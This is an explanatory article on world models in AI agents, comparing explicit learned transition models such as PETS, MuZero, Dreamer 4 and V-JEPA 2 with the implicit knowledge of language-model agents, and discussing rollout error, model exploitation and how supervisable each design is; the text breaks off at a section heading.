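# Explicit world models and implicit world knowledge in AI agents

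## Two ways an agent can know its world

An AI agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again until it has finished its task. Examples include chess programs and assistants that edit code or manage files. To choose well, an agent needs some basis for expecting one action to turn out better than another, and engineers have provided this in two ways. One is to build a separate component, called a world model, that predicts what each action would lead to, and let the agent search those predictions for a good plan. The other is to train one large network, now usually a language model, until it produces sensible actions directly. Any knowledge it has of the consequences of actions is spread across its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

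The difference affects both how well agents perform and how people can supervise them. An engineer can query a separate world model before the agent acts, but a single network has no obvious part to query. The most capable general-purpose agents of 2026 are language models, so in practice most supervisors are working with a single network.

### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The *state* of an environment is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next. In chess, the state is the position of the pieces, whose turn it is and a few facts about earlier moves. An *action* is anything the agent can do in a given state. The *transition function*, written P(s' | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes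 action a in state s. The *reward* is a number attached to each step that measures progress on the task, and a cost is a reward with a minus sign.

Agents seldom see the whole state. A robot has only a camera image and an office assistant has only the text on a screen, so each must infer the rest from what has happened so far. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines a *policy* as π(a | h, g), the probability of each action a given the history h of observations and actions and the task g. The policy is usually a neural network, and training aims to maximize its average total reward.

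A *planner* is a procedure that compares possible sequences of actions by their predicted results and picks one. To predict these results, it needs a transition function or an approximation of one. It applies this function to the current state and the first action in a sequence, then to the predicted state and the next action, and so on. The resulting chain of predictions is a *rollout*. Errors accumulate along the chain, so many systems carry out only the first action of the chosen plan, observe the result, and plan again.

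In *model-based* learning, the agent learns a transition function from data and uses it to plan or to generate practice material for a policy. In *model-free* learning, the agent uses outcomes to adjust either its policy directly or an estimate of value (the total reward it can expect from a given point onwards), without learning a transition function.

A language model starts with *pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further on examples and by reinforcement learning. To make a *language-model agent*, they connect the model to a program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model generates text that includes a command, and the program runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The model then generates again. In the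 terms above, the language model is the policy and the growing text is the history.

### Three uses of "world model"

Researchers have no agreed definition of a world model, and they now use the term for at least three different things. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), contrasts a narrow sense from reinforcement learning, in which a world model is a learned transition function paired with a reward predictor, with a much looser sense, in which it is any general-purpose simulator.

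Some researchers use "world model" to mean a *state representation*, a record inside a network of the current state of its world. They say that a network has a world model if, for example, its internal activity reveals where the pieces are on a game board. But such a record does not by itself predict what follows from a move. For that reason, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for an approximation of P(s' | s, a), the probability of the next state given the current state and an action.

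That approximation, a *transition model*, is the older meaning. It does not require a particular kind of state. According to *Medical world models* (2026), the state can be a compact code that keeps only the information needed for prediction and control.

The third is a *simulator* of scenes. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) describes how, as generative AI improved, the term widened to include programs that build three-dimensional scenes, programs that generate video, and interactive environments made of text or video. Only some of these accept actions. A planner needs to predict what will happen if a hand pushes a glass. A generator trained only on video can continue a clip of the hand approaching the glass, but, as Zhu explains, its prediction averages over what people in the training footage tended to do next.

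From here on, "world model" means anything that predicts what state follows from a given state and action. This includes interactive simulators but not passive video generators or records of the present. An *explicit model-based agent* has a distinct world model that a planner or training procedure uses. *Implicit world knowledge* is predictive knowledge in a network's weights, with no distinct component that stores it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) makes a similar distinction, based on whether one can query the transition model directly to simulate a future.

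### Where the dispute began

The case for an internal model predates digital computers. Craik (1943), a psychologist, proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* that thought works by imitating external events. An organism that had in its head a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and respond to situations before they arose. In his example, an engineer works out in thought whether a bridge design will hold, which is cheaper than building each candidate and sending a train across. For Craik, a model must work in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter, but need not look like it. Kelvin's tide predictor, for instance, was a set of pulleys on levers that combined oscillations so that its output followed the water level. Craik also warned that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere.

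Sutton (1991), in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, turned a version of this idea into a learning program. A Dyna agent uses its experience to update a model of what its actions do. It plans with that model a little at a time, even when the model is wrong in places, and compiles the results into its reactions. It acts by reacting, with no planning between perception and action.

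In the same year, Brooks argued in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) that much of this machinery was unnecessary. He divided a robot's control system into parallel units that each connected perception directly to action, and reported that robots built this way ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Richens and colleagues sum up his position as the claim that the world is its own best model. On this view, a robot that can look at the corridor has little need to predict it. It is less clear how far Brooks meant this to go. According to a later retrospective, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he remarked that critics often took him to be advocating no representation at all.

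Brooks's advice has held up fairly well over three decades of engineering. Richens and colleagues concede that agents trained without an explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks, though their own theorem holds that a sufficiently general agent must contain a world model even if nobody built one in. His advice is weakest when a mistake is permanent, because an agent that observes the result of an irreversible action can no longer undo it. Office work involves many such actions, often on computers. *Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, proposed studying agents in operating systems and databases, partly because experiments there cost little.

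### Deleting a database

Suppose an agent has copied an old database to a new server and must now delete the original. Copies are sometimes incomplete. The probability of losing data is 0.05 if the agent deletes the original immediately and 0.001 if it verifies the copy first. Verification takes 1 unit of time and money, and losing the data is as bad as losing 1,000 units.

An explicit model-based agent could hold the relevant part of the transition function as a table:

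| State | Action | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, unverified | Verify | Copied, verified | 1 |
| Copied, unverified | Delete | Data lost | 0.05 |
| Copied, unverified | Delete | Data safe on new server | 0.95 |
| Copied, verified | Delete | Data lost | 0.001 |
| Copied, verified | Delete | Data safe on new server | 0.999 |

The planner rolls out both plans. Deleting at once has an expected cost of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. Verifying and then deleting has an expected cost of 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2, so the planner picks verification. Verification has the lower expected cost as long as the true risk of an unverified deletion exceeds 0.002. But if someone had entered 0.0015 in the second row, the planner would have computed an expected cost of 1.5 for deleting at once and deleted the original without verifying. An auditor could find that mistake by comparing the table with records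 of past copies.

After enough trials, a simple model-free learner would make the same choice, but it would have only two value estimates, a loss of about 50 for deleting at once and about 2 for verifying first, and no estimate of how often copies fail. A thousand unverified deletions during those trials would destroy about fifty databases. If the database turned out to hold test data worth only 10, the planner would immediately recompute the expected losses (0.5 for immediate deletion, 1.01 for verification) and skip the check, while the learner would keep verifying until new experience had corrected its estimates.

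A language-model agent given the same job receives the instruction, generates the words "verify first", and issues a command that counts the rows in both databases. The counts match, so it issues the deletion. This is the right behavior, but nobody can point to where the 0.05 is stored. The training text presumably contained manuals that recommend checking a copy, and stories by people who had failed to check. The model may have generated the phrase because something in its weights predicts data loss, or because careful administrators tend to write that phrase at that point. In a routine case, both explanations lead to the same command. They would lead to different commands if, say, a faulty verification tool corrupted whatever it read. An agent following habit would still run the check, while one that predicted the corruption would not. Zhu argues more generally that producing plausible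 sequences does not imply an accurate grasp of what actions do, and that standard pretraining gives little guarantee of accuracy on unfamiliar interventions or long chains of events.

A supervisor could prompt the model to estimate how likely the copy is to be incomplete, and the estimate might be sensible. But it would be a further output of the network, and nothing in the design ensures that the same figure played any part in the decision to verify.

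### Separable, readable, bypassed

A supervisor who saw only the commands could not tell the planner from the language model. Three questions that can be asked of any agent reveal how they differ.

A world model is *separable* if someone can query, test and replace it without changing the agent's goal or planner. The table is separable. An engineer who learns that the copying tool has developed a fault can change 0.05 to 0.2, adjust the matching 0.95, and leave everything else alone. Oh considers separability a main advantage of explicit models because the same predictions can then be used for a new task with a new goal. For the language-model agent, the engineer can add a warning to the prompt, but changing what the weights encode about copying tools requires retraining, which has side effects that are hard to foresee. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) finds that the problem is worse in current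 language-model agents, where fragments of a world model are scattered across prompts, weights, stored documents, tools and controlling code, making them hard to inspect and update.

A world model is *readable* if a person can interpret its states and predictions. The table is readable because its states have English names. Many learned world models instead encode the state as a long list of numbers with no assigned meanings. Engineers can attach a decoder that turns the list back into an image, but Oh treats the decoder as optional because planning can succeed without it. Craik's tide predictor was similar. A model can therefore be fully separable and still be very hard for a person to interpret.

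The remaining question is whether the agent can *bypass* its world model, choosing actions by a route that does not depend on the model's predictions. Suppose the database agent has the table and the planner but also a trained reflex that deletes old files when the disk is nearly full. If the reflex issues the command, the accuracy of the table does not affect the decision. Among real designs, Dyna uses its model to shape its reactions beforehand but does not consult it when acting. Zhu describes a robotics system called Fast-WAM, whose developers trained one model to predict both video and actions. At run time it generates actions without predicting any future frames, so a supervisor would have no predicted video to inspect. It still performs about as well as systems that predict both, and prediction seems to have helped during training.

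### A range of designs

These cases already resist sorting into two boxes, and there is a mathematical reason for that. Zhu considers the joint probability of the agent's next action a and the observation o' that follows it, and splits it in two:

p(o', a | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o' | h, a, g)

The first factor is a policy, and the second is a world model at the level of observations. In the database case, the policy gives the probability that the agent verifies, and the world model gives the probability that the check then reports a match. Engineers can train a separate network for each factor or a single network for both. A language model trained on transcripts of agents at work automatically learns both, because a transcript alternates between commands and results and the model learns to predict every token. The model therefore uses the same weights to choose actions and to predict their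 consequences.

Many designs fall between the table and the bare language model. MuZero and Dreamer, two well-known families of learning agents, each learn a separate world model encoded in numbers. MuZero searches with it, while Dreamer uses it to train a policy. Other developers add a simulator to a language model. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) cites WebDreamer and WebEvolver, which predict how a website will respond before the agent clicks. It notes that this approach requires extra computation at every step and that the simulator and policy may not match. It proposes training the agent itself to make these predictions instead. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) uses a small trained model to predict the outcomes of actions and assemble the outline of a plan, and a separate language model to do the planning. The small model's predictions are explicit, so its developers can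 check them against what happened.

A design's position on this range does not settle all three questions. MuZero's model is separate from its search procedure, but people cannot interpret the model's states. A web simulator that describes the next page in plain English is far easier to read, but if the language model can still click on anything, the description does not constrain its actions.

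## How agents with a separate learned model plan

In the database example, someone entered the transition probabilities by hand, which is practical for a table with five rows. A robot arm or a video game has far too many states to list, so the agent must learn the transition function from recorded experience. It can then use the learned model to plan while acting, or train a policy inside the model before acting.

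### The basic loop

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, described an algorithm called PETS that plans at the moment of acting. They tested it on simulated machines, including a two-legged runner known as half-cheetah. It works as follows:

1. The agent acts at random for one trial, and the program stores every transition: the state s, the action a and the next state s'.
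2. A neural network trains on the stored transitions until it can predict s' from s and a.
3. At each moment of the next trial, a planner proposes many action sequences and uses the network to roll each one out.
4. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and plans again from there.
5. After the trial, the program adds the new transitions to the store and trains the network again.

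The last step is needed because the random actions in the first trial produce no data about running, so a model fitted only to that trial would be unreliable in the states that a competent runner passes through.

In step 2, the network outputs two figures for each number in the next state: a prediction μ and a variance v, which measures how far off the prediction is likely to be. The loss for one such number is

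(μ − s')² / v + log v

and training minimizes the sum over all numbers and all transitions. Suppose a prediction misses by 2. With a variance of 1 the loss is 4, and with a variance of 4 it is 1 + 1.39 = 2.39. If the prediction is exact, the losses are 0 and 1.39. Vague predictions therefore pay off only where the network really does miss.

The planner in step 3 uses the cross-entropy method. It draws action sequences from a bell curve, simulates them in the learned model, keeps the ones with the highest predicted reward, fits a new bell curve to those and repeats. For each sequence, PETS simulates 20 copies of the current state, each with its own random draws, and averages their predicted rewards.

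On the half-cheetah task, PETS matched the final scores of two leading model-free methods of the time, using 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization. This data efficiency was the main argument for learned models in 2018, and it still matters when each trial wears down a robot.

PETS had two advantages that most agents lack. The state arrived as a short list of physical quantities, and the reward was a known formula. An engineer could therefore change the reward and keep the model, and could check a predicted state by looking at it. With a camera as the only input, the designer must decide what the model should predict. Three well-known systems illustrate the options:

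| | MuZero (2019) | Dreamer 4 (2025) | V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Recent screens or board positions, candidate actions | Past video frames, mouse and keyboard actions | Camera image, arm position, candidate actions |
| Model's output | Reward, value, policy, next hidden state | Next frame in compressed form | Features of the next frame |
| What the system searches | A tree of possible moves | Nothing when acting; the policy trains in rollouts beforehand | Action sequences that lead towards a goal image |
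| Planner runs when the agent acts | Yes | No | Yes |

### MuZero: searching a tree of hidden states

DeepMind's AlphaZero had already reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching ahead with the rules of the game, which its developers supplied. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed the rules and had the program learn a substitute. MuZero consists of three functions, each a neural network:

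- The representation function h turns past observations into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy (which moves look promising) and a value (the expected total reward from there): pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

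Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search over hidden states, not board positions, starting from s⁰. Each simulation follows promising or little-explored actions down the tree, uses g to add one new hidden state at the end, evaluates that state with f, and passes the result back up the branch. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari video games, the agent chooses a move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search tried it.

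For training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, applies h to the start and unrolls g for five steps using the actions that the agent really took. It then compares the predictions with what happened:

loss = Σₖ [ lʳ(u, rᵏ) + lᵛ(z, vᵏ) + lᵖ(π, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the observed reward. The target z is the final result in a board game; in Atari it is the reward over the next several steps plus an estimate of the reward after that. The target π is the distribution of moves that the search produced, so the policy network learns to imitate the search. The last term keeps the weights small.

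MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best model-free agent at the time. MuZero used 20 billion frames of experience, while R2D2 used 37.5 billion. A MuZero variant limited to 200 million frames reached 731%, compared with 431% for the best model-free competitor.

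Planning during play contributed a good deal to MuZero's performance in Go, where it kept improving when it had ten seconds to search, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, the gain flattened out at around 100 simulations, and the agent played well with just one, which amounts to following the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. Search still mattered during training. When they swapped in a model-free objective on Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. In Atari, then, MuZero comes close to the bypass described earlier, because its operators could switch the search off and lose few points, but they would then have no rollouts to inspect.

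### Dreamer: practising inside the model

The Dreamer agents do all their planning during training rather than while acting. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to PlaNet (2019), which learned a compact model from pixels and planned with it. The first Dreamer (2020) used such a model to train a policy in imagined rollouts. DreamerV2 (2021) mastered Atari, and DreamerV3 (2023) handled a wide range of tasks with the same training settings.

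*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) applies the idea to Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools in an open world. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without interacting with the game during training. This restriction imitates robotics, where letting a partly trained agent experiment can be slow and dangerous.

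Training has three phases. In the first, one network learns to compress video frames, and a second learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. The second works like an image generator. During training, the program mixes noise into the frames, and the network must restore the clean version z. The loss is

(0.9τ + 0.1) × ‖ẑ − z‖²

where ẑ is the network's guess and τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a clean frame), so lightly corrupted frames count most. A further term teaches the network to take large denoising steps. It can then generate a frame in four passes, fast enough to run the imagined game in real time on one graphics processor.

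In the second phase, the developers attach small output networks, called heads, to the frame predictor. A policy head learns to imitate the human players, and a reward head learns to recognize when a task has succeeded. In the third phase, the agent practices in rollouts that each start from a recorded situation. The policy head picks an action, the model generates the next frame, the reward head scores it, and the cycle repeats. A value head estimates the total reward still to come. Training makes actions that turned out better than this estimate more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for straying far from the human-like policy. The frame predictor's weights stay fixed during this phase.

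When Dreamer 4 plays the real game, it runs the network once on what it sees, and the policy head outputs mouse and keyboard commands without generating future frames or comparing plans. The policy still takes its inputs from inside the world model, so swapping in a different world model would require retraining the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, compares this sequence of pretraining and reinforcement learning to the training of language models, except that a language model is both the policy and the world model.

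Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes. It was the first agent to do this after learning only from recordings. Because this amounts to only about seven successes, the results on intermediate goals are more informative. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a policy built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model that handles images and text. Training inside its world model raised success rates above those of the same network trained only to imitate, and the gain was larger for harder goals.

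Hafner and colleagues also tested the model apart from the agent, by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In Oasis, an earlier Minecraft simulator, the player completed five, partly because large structures that nobody had built appeared after the player placed the first few blocks. But Dreamer 4's model retains only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

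### V-JEPA 2: planning towards a picture

Most details of a video frame do not matter for action. A robot reaching for a cup does not need the position of each leaf on the tree outside. In 2022 Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models as a route to capable agents, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a network predicts learned features of a scene instead of its pixels.

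In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a robot planner on this principle at Meta. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the features of the missing parts. The encoder learns how scenes tend to change, but not how a robot's actions affect them. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC ("action-conditioned"), on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This network predicts the features of the next frame from the features of the frames so far, the arm's position, and an action. Each action is seven numbers that give the change in position, orientation and grip.

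The loss has two parts. The first sums the absolute differences between predicted and actual features one step ahead. The second does the same for two steps ahead, with the network using its own first prediction as input.

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns it into features z_g, and the planner looks for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimize

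E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖₁

where ẑ_T is the predicted features after the last action. The search method is the same guided guessing as in PETS. The arm carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. There is no reward and no trained policy, so every action depends on the model's predictions.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with ten trials per task in each. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and moved the cup to a new place in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained to imitate human operators, grasped the cup in 15% of trials and never grasped the box, and it moved the cup in 15% and the box in 10%. Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed the moving task.

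These results depended on a lot of help. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one step ahead. For the moving task, people supplied two intermediate pictures, which split the long problem into short ones. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of other early JEPA planners promising but limited.

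RoboJEPA, a 2026 system from Zholus and colleagues, needs less help than earlier systems and plans towards a single picture of the finished scene. It keeps the frozen-encoder design, with a predictor of up to 8 billion parameters and data from 12 kinds of robot. The largest version grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them elsewhere in 27%. On the same three tasks, π0.5, a policy that maps a camera image and a written instruction directly to actions, scored 5%, 0% and 53%. The researchers caution against ranking the systems by these results, because the two received their goals in different forms and were trained differently. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its robot data. A goal picture avoids that problem, but somebody has to stage the finished scene and photograph it first. Planning also still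 takes several seconds on multiple processors.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, point out that features that are easy to predict may omit information a controller needs. They added training terms that tie the features to the robot's physical position and to the action that caused each change, and reached success rates of 100%, 98% and 87% on three benchmark tasks. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several models, each predicting over a longer period than the one below it.

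### Errors that grow along a rollout

Long plans are hard for all these systems because a rollout feeds each prediction back in as the next input. Suppose a model of a robot arm makes a fresh error of 1 millimeter at every step. What happens to the total depends on how the system treats an existing error. A damped system shrinks it, perhaps by a factor of 0.8 per step. An unstable one, such as a pole balanced on end, enlarges it, perhaps by a factor of 1.2. If all the errors point the same way, the total grows like this:

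| Steps predicted | Factor 0.8 | Factor 1.0 | Factor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| 5 | 3.4 mm | 5 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 10 | 4.5 mm | 10 mm | 26 mm |
| 20 | 4.9 mm | 20 mm | 187 mm |

The one-step accuracy is the same in all three columns, but after 20 steps one model is still useful and another is off by about the length of a hand.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a general limit on the damage. Let γ be the discount factor, which reduces the weight of each later reward, so that 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count. Let ε be the largest expected error in the model's one-step probabilities, and r_max the largest possible reward. If the policy stays the same as the one that collected the data, its real return falls short of the predicted return by at most

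2γ · r_max · ε / (1 − γ)²

If ε = 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then γ = 0.9 gives an effective horizon of about ten steps and a gap of at most 1.8, against a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is about a hundred steps and the bound is 198, which guarantees nothing because the maximum return is 100. Making the horizon ten times longer raises the bound about a hundredfold. This is a worst case, and Janner and colleagues say their analysis is too pessimistic in practice. For example, a related bound, taken literally, implies that the model should never be used. When they measured real models, they found that more training data also made predictions lose less accuracy under new policies.

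To limit the effect of model errors, the MBPO algorithm starts from a state the agent has actually visited, rolls the model forward a few steps, and adds the result to the policy's training data. On a simulated four-legged robot, it needed 300,000 real steps to reach the score that SAC reached in 3 million. On a one-legged hopper, the best schedule began with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps. Using single-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaced the fixed schedule with rollouts that adapt to an estimate of where the model is reliable.

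A planner that must work around an obstacle sometimes has to look more than a few steps ahead, so more recent systems try to make long rollouts accurate. Image generators are commonly trained to predict the direction from noise to image. Dreamer 4 found that this method leaves small flaws that build up frame after frame, and that measuring the loss on the clean frame instead cut a standard video error score from 326 to 151. It also adds a little noise to past frames during generation to make the network robust to flaws in the frames it has generated. RoboJEPA lengthened the rollouts in the last phase of training from two steps to ten, which substantially lowered the prediction error of its larger models. Zidan and colleagues still list compounding error among the field's persistent problems in 2026.

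### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner makes the model's errors worse because it favors plans that the model overrates. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each plan's value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will look about 3.2 better than it is. With ten plans, the figure would be about 1.5, so the overestimate grows as the planner compares more plans.

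Model errors that make an action look too safe do more damage than errors that make it look too risky. In the database example, setting the risk of an unverified deletion too high would have done no harm, since the agent would have verified the copy anyway. The engineer set it too low, so the agent deleted the original without checking the copy. Researchers call acting on such overly favourable errors *model exploitation*, and it affects policies trained in a model as well as planners that search it.

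One defence against model errors is to train several models and distrust a plan that works in only one of them. PETS uses five networks, each trained on a different random resampling of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ where it is scarce. PETS scores a plan by averaging 20 simulated runs spread across the networks, so an overestimate by one network inflates only part of the average. In a comparison by Chua and colleagues, ensembles of networks that predict a variance did best on every task except the simplest, and a single network without a variance did worst. However, PETS applies no penalty when the networks' predictions differ, so it can still choose a plan because one prediction is far too optimistic.

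Short rollouts also help keep a policy from exploiting errors in the model. Janner and colleagues tested for exploitation by comparing a trained policy's return in the model with its return in the real simulator. The two were closely correlated on the hopper, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would have led it to overestimate. They also used an ensemble, so the result can't be attributed to short rollouts alone.

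Other designers keep the agent close to behavior that the model has seen. Assran and colleagues limited each of the robot's movements to about 13 centimeters because larger ones were rare in the training data. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human play has a similar effect. Half of Dreamer 4's training mixture consisted of clips in which a player completes a task, and its developers excluded these clips when training the frame predictor. A model that saw too many successes would predict success too readily, and the policy would then practice on tasks that were easier than the real ones. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, trained a classifier to tell real transitions from imagined ones, and trained the policy to avoid states where the classifier could spot the imagined ones.

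All of these measures have a drawback. An agent confined to familiar states and actions cannot discover a plan that nobody has demonstrated, and finding such plans is one of the reasons to use a planner.

### Accurate models that control badly

Making the model more accurate does not reliably increase the reward an agent earns, as Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained to predict transitions, whereas the agent's purpose is to collect reward, and nothing in the basic loop connects the two. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, and compared each model's accuracy with the reward that a planner earned with it. On data from expert runs, planners with more accurate models tended to earn more, but on data covering the full range of states, there was no clear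 trend.

In one test, researchers altered a learned model of a cart to make the planner fail while keeping the model's predictions accurate. They adjusted only the last layer, about 1% of the weights. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, although the model's accuracy score improved slightly, so checking only the average prediction error would have missed the problem. The planned actions were almost the same as before except at one moment, when a small change in the predictions disrupted the controller.

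Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions near the best path. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. By 2023, when Wei, Lambert and colleagues surveyed the remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers had proposed several families of them but had not settled on how to train a model for control.

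The RoboJEPA experiments suggest that the mismatch depends partly on how the model is trained. In simulated kitchens, models with lower prediction error were better at reaching a target when the arm could move straight towards it, but this relationship weakened when a kitchen appliance blocked the way. In those kitchens, a planner with a 300-million-parameter model beat one with a model more than three times as large. After the developers switched to ten-step training rollouts, success again rose steadily with computing effort, although planners could not push an object to a target until the training run exceeded about 10²² arithmetic operations. These results are good evidence that average error can predict success within one family of models, if training resembles the intended use. An individual model could still, like Lambert's, have excellent average accuracy but be inaccurate where it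 matters for planning.

### Value equivalence, and why MuZero is hard to read

MuZero takes a more radical approach to the mismatch by not requiring its model to predict observations. Its loss has terms for reward, value and policy, but none for the next observation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the transition function has no training target of its own. A hidden state can therefore contain anything, as long as the reward, value and policy predictions computed from it match their targets.

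The theory behind this is *value equivalence*, which Grimm and colleagues formalized in 2020. Choose a set of policies and a set of value functions v. A model is equivalent to the real environment, for those sets, if the expected value of

r + γ · v(s')

is the same in both for every state, every policy in the first set and every v in the second. Many models can pass this test while being wrong about almost everything else. As the sets grow, fewer models pass, until only the true transition function is left. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's loss in these terms, using only value functions that describe what some policy would really earn.

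Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward only for collecting dust. A value-equivalent model must predict how much dust each route will yield. If breaking a vase does not affect the dust, the model need not represent the vase. Leaving it out is efficient and remedies objective mismatch, because the model's capacity goes to whatever affects the reward. But a person may then be unable to tell from the model whether the plan will break the vase. A decoder would not solve this, since it could only reconstruct what the hidden states contain.

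MuZero's model is still separable from the search, but its predictions are tied to one reward. A new goal therefore requires retraining the model, whereas PETS would need only a new reward formula.

The theory's guarantees also don't extend to policies outside the chosen set. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports experiments showing this limitation in MuZero, whose learned model struggled to evaluate policies unlike those in its training. The search still worked because MuZero's policy network steers it towards actions for which the model is more accurate. The model's predictions are least reliable for actions the agent has seldom tried, which are often the ones a supervisor would want to ask about.

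## Why model-free training and language models have led so far

MuZero, Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2-AC each learned to predict a narrow kind of environment, such as one game or a robot arm at a table. The agents used for software and office work in 2026 are language models, and most have no separate transition model. This lead has several explanations, some of which fit games better than office work. It also has exceptions, since the strongest chess programs still use search and neither approach clearly leads in robotics.

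### Knowledge that an agent's own experience cannot supply

A world model fitted to an agent's own transitions covers only what those transitions contain. For Dreamer 4, that meant about 15 weeks of recorded play. A language model's training text runs to around 10¹³ tokens. Yann LeCun estimates that a person would need 170,000 years to read that much, and *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a post that checks his figures, estimates about 95,000 years of nonstop reading. The text includes database manuals, tax guidance and millions of complaints about software that failed. A language model can therefore guess that database copies are sometimes incomplete without having to destroy databases to find out. No model learned from an agent's own transitions has come close to this breadth.

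Broad knowledge helps less when a task is unlike anything people have written about. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) invented a game called FLUX and specified it entirely in English. They turned the rules into a simulator with an explicit state and trained reinforcement-learning agents inside it. Those agents won about 79% of their games. Language models working from the text won about 11%, and they made illegal moves and lost track of the state. The reinforcement-learning agents had both an exact state and a great deal of practice, while the language models had neither, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages. It does show that general knowledge is a poor substitute for both together. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, tests for the same weakness.

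### Work that has no compact state

A transition function needs a state to work on. A chess position is easy to write down, since 77 characters describe it almost completely. Nobody can write the state of an office task as a short list of variables, because it includes the contents of all the relevant files, who has permission to change them, what a colleague did this morning and how a remote server will respond.

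A network could learn its own compact state, as the JEPA systems do. Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026) reproduces a statement in which LeCun's company AMI Labs describes models that learn abstract representations and ignore unpredictable details. That suits a robot, which can safely ignore the leaves outside the window. In a spreadsheet or a program, one misplaced character may cause the failure, and it is hard to know beforehand which one. A language model avoids this difficulty because its policy takes the history as input, and in office work much of that history is already text.

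If this explanation is right, language-model agents should struggle when the same kind of work is presented as images. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in January that the tasks agents could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research. But developers may also have trained agents less on screens than on code, which would produce the same gap.

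Office work has no compact state, which explains why no system like MuZero exists for it. Prediction is still possible, though. WebDreamer, for example, predicts how a website will respond to a click, and such a prediction can be a paragraph of English.

### A policy can absorb the results of planning

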